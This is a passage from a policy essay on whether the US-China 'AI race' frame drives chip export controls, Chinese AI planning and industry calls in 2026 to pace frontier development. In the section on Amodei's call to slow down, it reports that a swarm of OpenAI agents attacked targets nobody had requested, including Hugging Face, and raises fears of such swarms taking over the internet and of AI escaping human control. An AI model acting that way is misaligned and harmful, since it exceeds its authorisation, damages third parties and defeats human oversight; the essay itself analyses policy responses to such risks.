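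That may not have been the only reason. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said several technology chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist who used to advise Senate Democrats, told Binkley and O'Brien that the administration had competing factions, which would account for the sudden reversals.

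*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes even the weaker order that Trump signed twelve days later as a major change for an administration that had come to office promising to remove AI rules. The race argument had at most delayed the order and helped those who wanted a milder one.

Trump has been firmer in opposing anything that would slow development itself. When the heads of several leading labs backed a coordinated slowdown in September, he and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). In October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, yet announced a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six American companies (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). The companies can leave the accord whenever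 they like, so it does not force them to slow down.

### What China plans and what it spends

Chinese officials also describe AI as a competition, and some of their statements predate most American talk of a race. In its July 2017 AI plan, the State Council wrote that AI had become a new focus of international competition. The plan followed AlphaGo's victories and an American government strategy for AI research published the previous autumn. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in an official newspaper that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers".

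Abiri thinks race language has also loosened Chinese rules. A draft regulation of April 2023 would have made companies get approval for every generative AI service before release. The final version that July dropped the blanket requirement, and Reuters called it "far less onerous". Abiri admits that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because its officials deliberate in private. They were also worried about a weak economy that year, which would have been reason enough to regulate a growing industry less strictly.

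All of this is evidence that the rivalry is not purely an American invention, but it is weaker evidence of a race to AGI. The 2017 plan's main target was a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, by 2030. The AI+ initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025, aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet both targets without building the world's best model. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and nobody won any of those by inventing it first.

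Translation adds to the confusion. China's March 2026 five-year plan promises to explore paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. But Transformer points out that the phrase can equally mean "general-purpose AI", a system with uses across many industries. American readers who see it translated as "AGI" may therefore misunderstand what the drafters meant.

Some Chinese companies mean the same thing by AGI as Americans do. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Critics' claim that Chinese leaders in the field don't talk about superintelligence is therefore out of date, although Wu also sells cloud computing and has a commercial reason to predict that customers will need a lot of it. Some prominent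 Chinese scientists doubt the American approach. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, think that true AGI will need a body to act in the world.

Chinese companies' spending does not look like an attempt to win a race. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Alibaba said in early 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, while Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its sample of the world's AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

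Yet Chinese models have stayed close to the best American ones. By Abiri's figures, the performance gap fell from 9% to 2% in the thirteen months to early 2025. Defenders of the race frame can fairly ask how a country that wasn't racing caught up so quickly. Part of the answer is that following is easier than leading, since the leader has already shown which methods work. The gap also stopped closing. Stanford researchers put it at 2.7% in April 2026, no smaller than the figure from a year earlier. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but they are more consistent with China following closely than with it being about to overtake the United States.

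Chinese companies may also be spending less because they can't buy the chips, a possibility that should worry critics of the race frame. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would not make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on computing power. If so, Beijing's interest in adoption is partly an adjustment to scarcity. The plans alone don't show what Beijing would want if chips were plentiful.

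### The chip war as a feedback loop

American export controls and China's effort to make its own chips are the best candidate for a loop in which each side's moves provoke the other's. Whether they form such a loop depends partly on the order of events.

| When | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | | Starts a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan and aims to make most of its own chips by 2025 |
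| 2018–2020 | Cuts the telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers for three months, then restricts Huawei | Adds a second fund of about 204 billion yuan |
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and the machines that make them | |
| 2023 | Tightens the limits on AI chips | Restricts use of chips from the American company Micron, and exports of two metals used in chipmaking |
| May 2024 | | Adds a third fund of 344 billion yuan |
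| December 2024 | On the 2nd, restricts advanced memory chips and blacklists about 140 companies | On the 3rd, bans exports of three key minerals to the United States |
| July–September 2025 | Lets Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weakened chip | Questions Nvidia about security and discourages companies from buying its chips |
| December 2025 | Agrees to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers | |

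Race talk clearly influenced the 2022 export controls. In September that year, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in chips and some other technologies the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Previously, it had aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He was speaking at a conference held by an organisation that Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the work of his AI commission. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo describes how Washington's general concern about the misuse of AI turned, in 2021 and 2022, into a fear of what China might do if it reached AGI first. The Commerce Department's official justification was that China was using advanced chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. An official could have supported the controls on those grounds without believing in AGI.

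China's responses are easy to document too. Its export ban on minerals came a day after the American measures of December 2024, which leaves little doubt that the two were connected. Its third chip fund was about as large as the first two combined. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the process a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China may look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait.

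China's chip programme began in 2014, when hardly anyone in Washington was talking about an AI race. The cases of ZTE and Huawei then showed Chinese leaders how much damage American officials could do by cutting off supplies. The US export controls of 2022 strengthened a policy that China already had two strong reasons to pursue. Some of the increase in spending since then is probably a response to the controls, though the size of China's chip funds doesn't show how much.

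The chip controls have had two opposing effects. At a public debate on chip policy reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that his company had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". She took this as proof that the controls work. According to Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy journal, the controls are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have held it back. Both views can be right, because a chip shortage can hold back a Chinese lab one year and bring a Chinese chipmaker more customers the next.

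Huawei is the main beneficiary. A University of Technology Sydney analysis (UTS, 2025) describes its Ascend 910C chip as comparable to top American products and useful to countries that Western suppliers won't serve. Chinese developers have been less enthusiastic about Huawei's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on them, at the authorities' urging, but went back to Nvidia's after repeated technical failures. If that report is right, the state was pressing for self-sufficiency harder than the companies wanted.

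The loop is real, but it is about chips rather than AGI. A government that has lost access to foreign chips will want to make its own, whether it plans to use them for superintelligence, missiles or cars. China's chip drive would help any later attempt to reach AGI, and Americans can cite it as a sign of such an attempt. But David Sacks cited it as a reason to sell China more American chips.

### Selling to the rival

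If American leaders consistently believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world, they would hardly sell the main hardware needed to build it to China, their only serious rival. Trump agreed to the H200 chip sales in December 2025, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. A year later he told reporters that the chip is the most powerful weapon in the world. Either he doesn't mean that literally, or he thinks that controlling the supply is itself a way of winning.

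But Nvidia's chip sales in China are poor evidence that Washington has stopped racing. Krishnan measured success by market share, and by that measure every chip Nvidia sells there counts as an American gain. Washington has also kept controls in place, and it tightened the rules on remote access to American computing in November 2026, less than a year after agreeing to the sales.

China's response to looser American controls is harder for critics to explain. If the controls were driving China towards self-sufficiency, relaxing them should have reduced some of the pressure. But after the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to resume in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chips contained a hidden means of tracking or disabling them. Nvidia denied that they did. UTS (2025) judged that the accusation mattered more as a signal than for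 its truth, and expected China to push harder for home-made chips. By September the Chinese government was telling large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market.

Beijing may have wanted self-sufficiency all along, and American policy may have made little difference. Or it may have learned from the earlier controls that Washington could cut off supplies again at any time, in which case a change of policy could not undo their effect. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers still have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant supply chain. Between 2018 and 2025, Washington imposed, tightened, relaxed and reimposed limits on chips. Any planner watching this would want a domestic supplier, even in a year when relations were friendly.

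### The remark about addiction

China has visibly responded mostly to policy. Its ban on mineral exports followed new trade restrictions, and its chip funds followed years of dependence on foreign chips and several supply cut-offs. Speeches that came without new rules do not seem to have drawn a comparable response. But race talk made the restrictions easier to adopt in Washington, so it caused some of the damage they did. How much depends on whether officials would have adopted them for military reasons alone.

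The effects of words and policy are easiest to separate in an episode from 2025, when the two pointed in opposite directions. On July 15, as the United States was letting sales of the H20 chip to China resume, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the chip was not even America's third best. He said the idea was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the following month that senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and that regulators had discouraged H20 purchases partly because of them.

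The evidence is one report from unnamed sources, and Beijing had other reasons to favour Huawei. Lutnick was also describing a plan to keep China dependent, not just using a competitive metaphor, and Chinese officials would have had good reason to resist that plan however he had phrased it. But they had known for years that American companies wanted their business. In July they learned how a member of the cabinet saw the sale, and this seems to have lost Nvidia customers that the change in policy had just given back.

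## What dropping the race frame would change

Lutnick's remark may have done damage, but friendlier words would not necessarily have done as much good. Critics of the race frame have proposed several replacements, and governments and companies would have to do something different under each one.

### What the replacements ask for

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested describing AI as a shared priority for the good of the world, and stressing that countries need to cooperate as AI enters safety-critical systems such as transport. A government that took this seriously might fund joint research on disease, tell other countries about accidents and share ways of preventing them. This description suits work in which one country's success helps the others, but not military AI, since China doesn't benefit when an American drone works.

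In *Against the new space race*, the political scientist Inga Ulnicane criticised a popular version of the race frame, which compares AI development to the space race. The comparison presents AI as a contest between nations, whereas she wants both competition and cooperation to serve people. A government that agreed with her would judge its AI policy by whether hospitals and schools worked better, and it might buy a foreign system that improved them.

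The space race was less of an all-out contest than the comparison implies. In January 1967, two and a half years before Americans landed on the Moon, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bars countries from claiming the Moon as territory and from putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Both countries kept racing under these limits, and they did not give up the word "race".

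Arbel and Tokson think the prize for winning is much smaller than politicians suppose, and they want the United States to lead through safety. The US government would then spend more on making AI reliable and try to write standards that other countries adopt. Aviation shows that this kind of leadership is valuable and can be lost. Other countries long relied on the American regulator's judgement of American aircraft, but after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the plane two days before the United States did.

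The phrase "race to the top" keeps the metaphor but changes what companies compete over. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a company to show that responsible practices are possible and make its competitors want to copy them. He explains that the phrase does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

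This is the only replacement that gives a company a reason to stay near the front, because a leader has more influence over other companies. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence does not justify the speedup. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which encourages its competitors to do both, and that its idea of the top is far too low. Amodei concedes that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep some of its influence. The recruiting story is also weak evidence because, as Mowshowitz points out, job applicants may name whichever practice they think will please Anthropic.

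### Competition under a softer name

Defenders of the race frame can object that dropping it changes only one side's vocabulary. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own, and Aumann argued that a rival may learn nothing from a promise of restraint. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept any slowdown agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. If he is right, an American government could stop talking about winning and China could still reject its terms.

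Competition also puts pressure on people who don't listen to politicians' speeches. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, and he expected AI to match him at this work within six months or a year. He reasoned that other companies' models would end his career even if he slacked off, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

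Liu also wanted to keep going because he feared a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. OpenAI's founders had a similar fear of Google in 2015. Softer language from Washington would do little to ease Liu's fear, because he was worried about what the winner would do with the technology.

Investors also add pressure, and shareholders who want growth will want it whatever a company calls its strategy. Martin, a former Treasury official, reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing in September to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell when the two companies' chief executives called for a slowdown. Martin adds that spending on AI could reach 2.5% of American national income in 2027, so a decision that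 hurt these companies would probably affect the whole economy.

Planners who stop thinking about a contest may also overlook a real threat. In 1919 the British cabinet told the armed forces to assume that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. Ministers kept renewing this assumption, which helped hold down military spending, and dropped it only in 1932, ten months before Hitler took power.

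A planner can watch for threats without treating every advance as part of a race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, then asks what a country would be leading in, by how much and for how long. It would be a serious danger if a Chinese system could disable American weapons with a cyberattack that American systems could neither detect nor recover from. If a Chinese model ranked higher on a general leaderboard, that might mean nothing. An official who asks Bauschard's questions is more likely to notice the dangerous case than one who asks who is winning.

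The suspicion that friendlier language is public relations is harder to dismiss. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can become a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei proposed slowing it. The company was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that held every company to the same pace would leave the leader in front. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf's objection to letting the industry police itself would still stand, because the public would have to take Amodei's word for it.

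### What has to come with the words

New language is more likely to change conduct if each side can check what the other is doing. The payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma show why. Mutual restraint was worth 4 to each country, mutual racing 2, racing alone 5 and being left behind 0. Suppose inspectors might catch a secret racer early enough for the other country to start racing too, leaving each with 2. Cheating is then worth 5 if it succeeds and 2 if it doesn't, compared with 4 for mutual restraint.

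Once the chance of detection passes one-third, cheating on a restrained rival is worth less on average than the 4 from mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. If the chance is 50%, a country should hold back when it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Reassurances can now change a country's decision, which they could not do in the original game.

The technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other is still immature. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for developing it faster and for extending the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. So people who want verification don't always want to drop the race frame, and some see winning as a way to get a better agreement.

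Shared rules can do for companies what inspectors might do for states, since one law can bind every American lab. In November Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole. None of this requires the companies to like each other or stop competing.

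Governments can also change what winning is worth, as the Outer Space Treaty did. To change Beijing's incentives, Salib argues that the United States should threaten to throttle China's progress and be ready to do so, but give up the throttling in exchange for a mutual deal on pacing. Accepting the deal could become Beijing's best choice if refusing it would do China enough harm. But Chinese leaders have treated earlier American restrictions as a reason to become self-sufficient, and they could take a new threat the same way. Offering China a secure share of the benefits would instead make coming second less bad, though China would have to believe that the offer would last.

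### Amodei's call to slow down

The autumn of 2026 offers a partial test of what new language can do. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written by the lab employees who petitioned the US government in July, said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist of another AI company, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, which is the kind of knowledge players in an assurance game need.

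On September 12, Amodei took up their phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

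He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

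Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and that progress would still seem fast.

Amodei's passage on China keeps most of the race frame. Bauschard quotes him as agreeing with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei thought that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would take risks that American companies avoid, and that if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning in his writing on safety that advanced AI may escape human control, while treating it in his writing on China as a weapon that obeys the state that built it.

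Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. If China was about seven months behind, as a witness told Congress in April, American companies could not take even one extra year without either a Chinese slowdown or a longer lead. Anthropic has argued for the longer lead. It wants the United States and its allies to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models, which it says might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Officials in Beijing would see the tighter controls first, and might reasonably doubt that a slowdown would follow.

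Sam Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He said OpenAI had been discussing the question for weeks and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Martin writes that Google's leadership also agreed, so all four top American companies had taken the same public position within 24 hours.

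Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But a company that would slow down once it had this assurance is in an assurance game. This affects how much the September statements could achieve. If the companies meant them, they mostly need a way to check on each other. If each would secretly prefer to keep its pace while the others slow down, they need a law with penalties, and we can learn very little from their statements.

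Trump rejected the idea almost immediately and, Grech reports, presented pacing as giving China an advantage. On September 14 he called the essay's premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took his side. Amodei had tried to preempt this objection by limiting the slowdown to the size of the American lead, but Trump and Leavy raised it anyway. Perhaps Trump would have rejected any slowdown, but the episode suggests that a proposal that accepts the danger of a Chinese lead can easily lose to someone who states that danger more forcefully.

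According to Grech, neither Altman nor Musk publicly defended the position between Trump's attack and September 17. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies agreed to a voluntary safety accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Amodei later said that it also encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord included some of the safety proposals but left out the part about speed.

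### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments cooperated a little more than their rhetoric would suggest. Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. They also agreed to open a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Bessent had worked on the channel at talks with Chinese officials before the summit.

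*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) compares Trump's stated view that beating China is the main thing in AI with his decision to open a channel with Beijing. The two are compatible. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 without intending to end the Cold War. Such a channel can keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which makes a race less dangerous without slowing it. But it was unclear which AI incidents would be serious enough for either side to use the new channel, or what they would have to tell each other.

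The White House also said that both leaders had agreed at the summit to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a term Trump dislikes. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government's announcement, which refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The two statements are otherwise nearly identical. Beijing accepted the arrangement and kept its own vocabulary, which suggests that two governments can cooperate without agreeing on how to describe what they are doing, and shows how little control either has over the other's language.

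The American side soon set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote that it must not drift towards global governance, and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He treated shared rules as the main risk of such talks, whereas the kind of cooperative frame Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind would make them the purpose.

Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without going into what it means. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control, while Trump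 opposed global rules that could constrain the technology.

The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers far more decisions, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to pressing a button when a machine recommends it. An outside inspector would struggle to tell whether either army was complying.

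Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes the new curbs as a test of the improved relations, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) found the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. If Chinese officials respond mainly to policy, as they have for most of the past decade, they probably learned more about American intentions from the chip restrictions than from the friendly tone.

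### Whether anything slowed

New leading models kept appearing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, eight weeks after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In his November essay, he wrote that "now everything is happening faster."

These releases weaken the hope that agreement among the companies would be enough, but they are a poor measure of whether the companies had begun to slow down. Much of the work on a model released in early November may have taken place before September. Amodei's definition of pacing also allows new models as long as the safety work keeps up. Outsiders can't distinguish a paced release from an ordinary one unless the company states in advance how fast it intends to go.

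Some conduct did change. Amodei reported that outside evaluators had begun working with Anthropic. Altman had said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares. That is a more costly signal than a social media post, though a company can have other reasons to wait. Neither step required anyone to build more slowly. Evaluators inside a company could matter a great deal later, because someone would have to verify any agreement on pace.

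The events of the autumn still don't show what dropping the race frame would do, mainly because nobody in power dropped it. Amodei proposed slowing down without losing the lead, and Trump was still talking about winning the race for superintelligence on December 4. Only 12 weeks had passed since the essay, too little time for Congress to pass a law or for two suspicious governments to work out inspections. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering giving its accord legal force, but until that happens, any company can ignore the accord when a competitor pulls ahead.

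Even a clear slowdown would have been hard to attribute to the change in how lab leaders talked about racing. The attack by OpenAI's agents had given every lab a better reason to fear its own models, so what the labs stood to lose by racing had changed at the same time.
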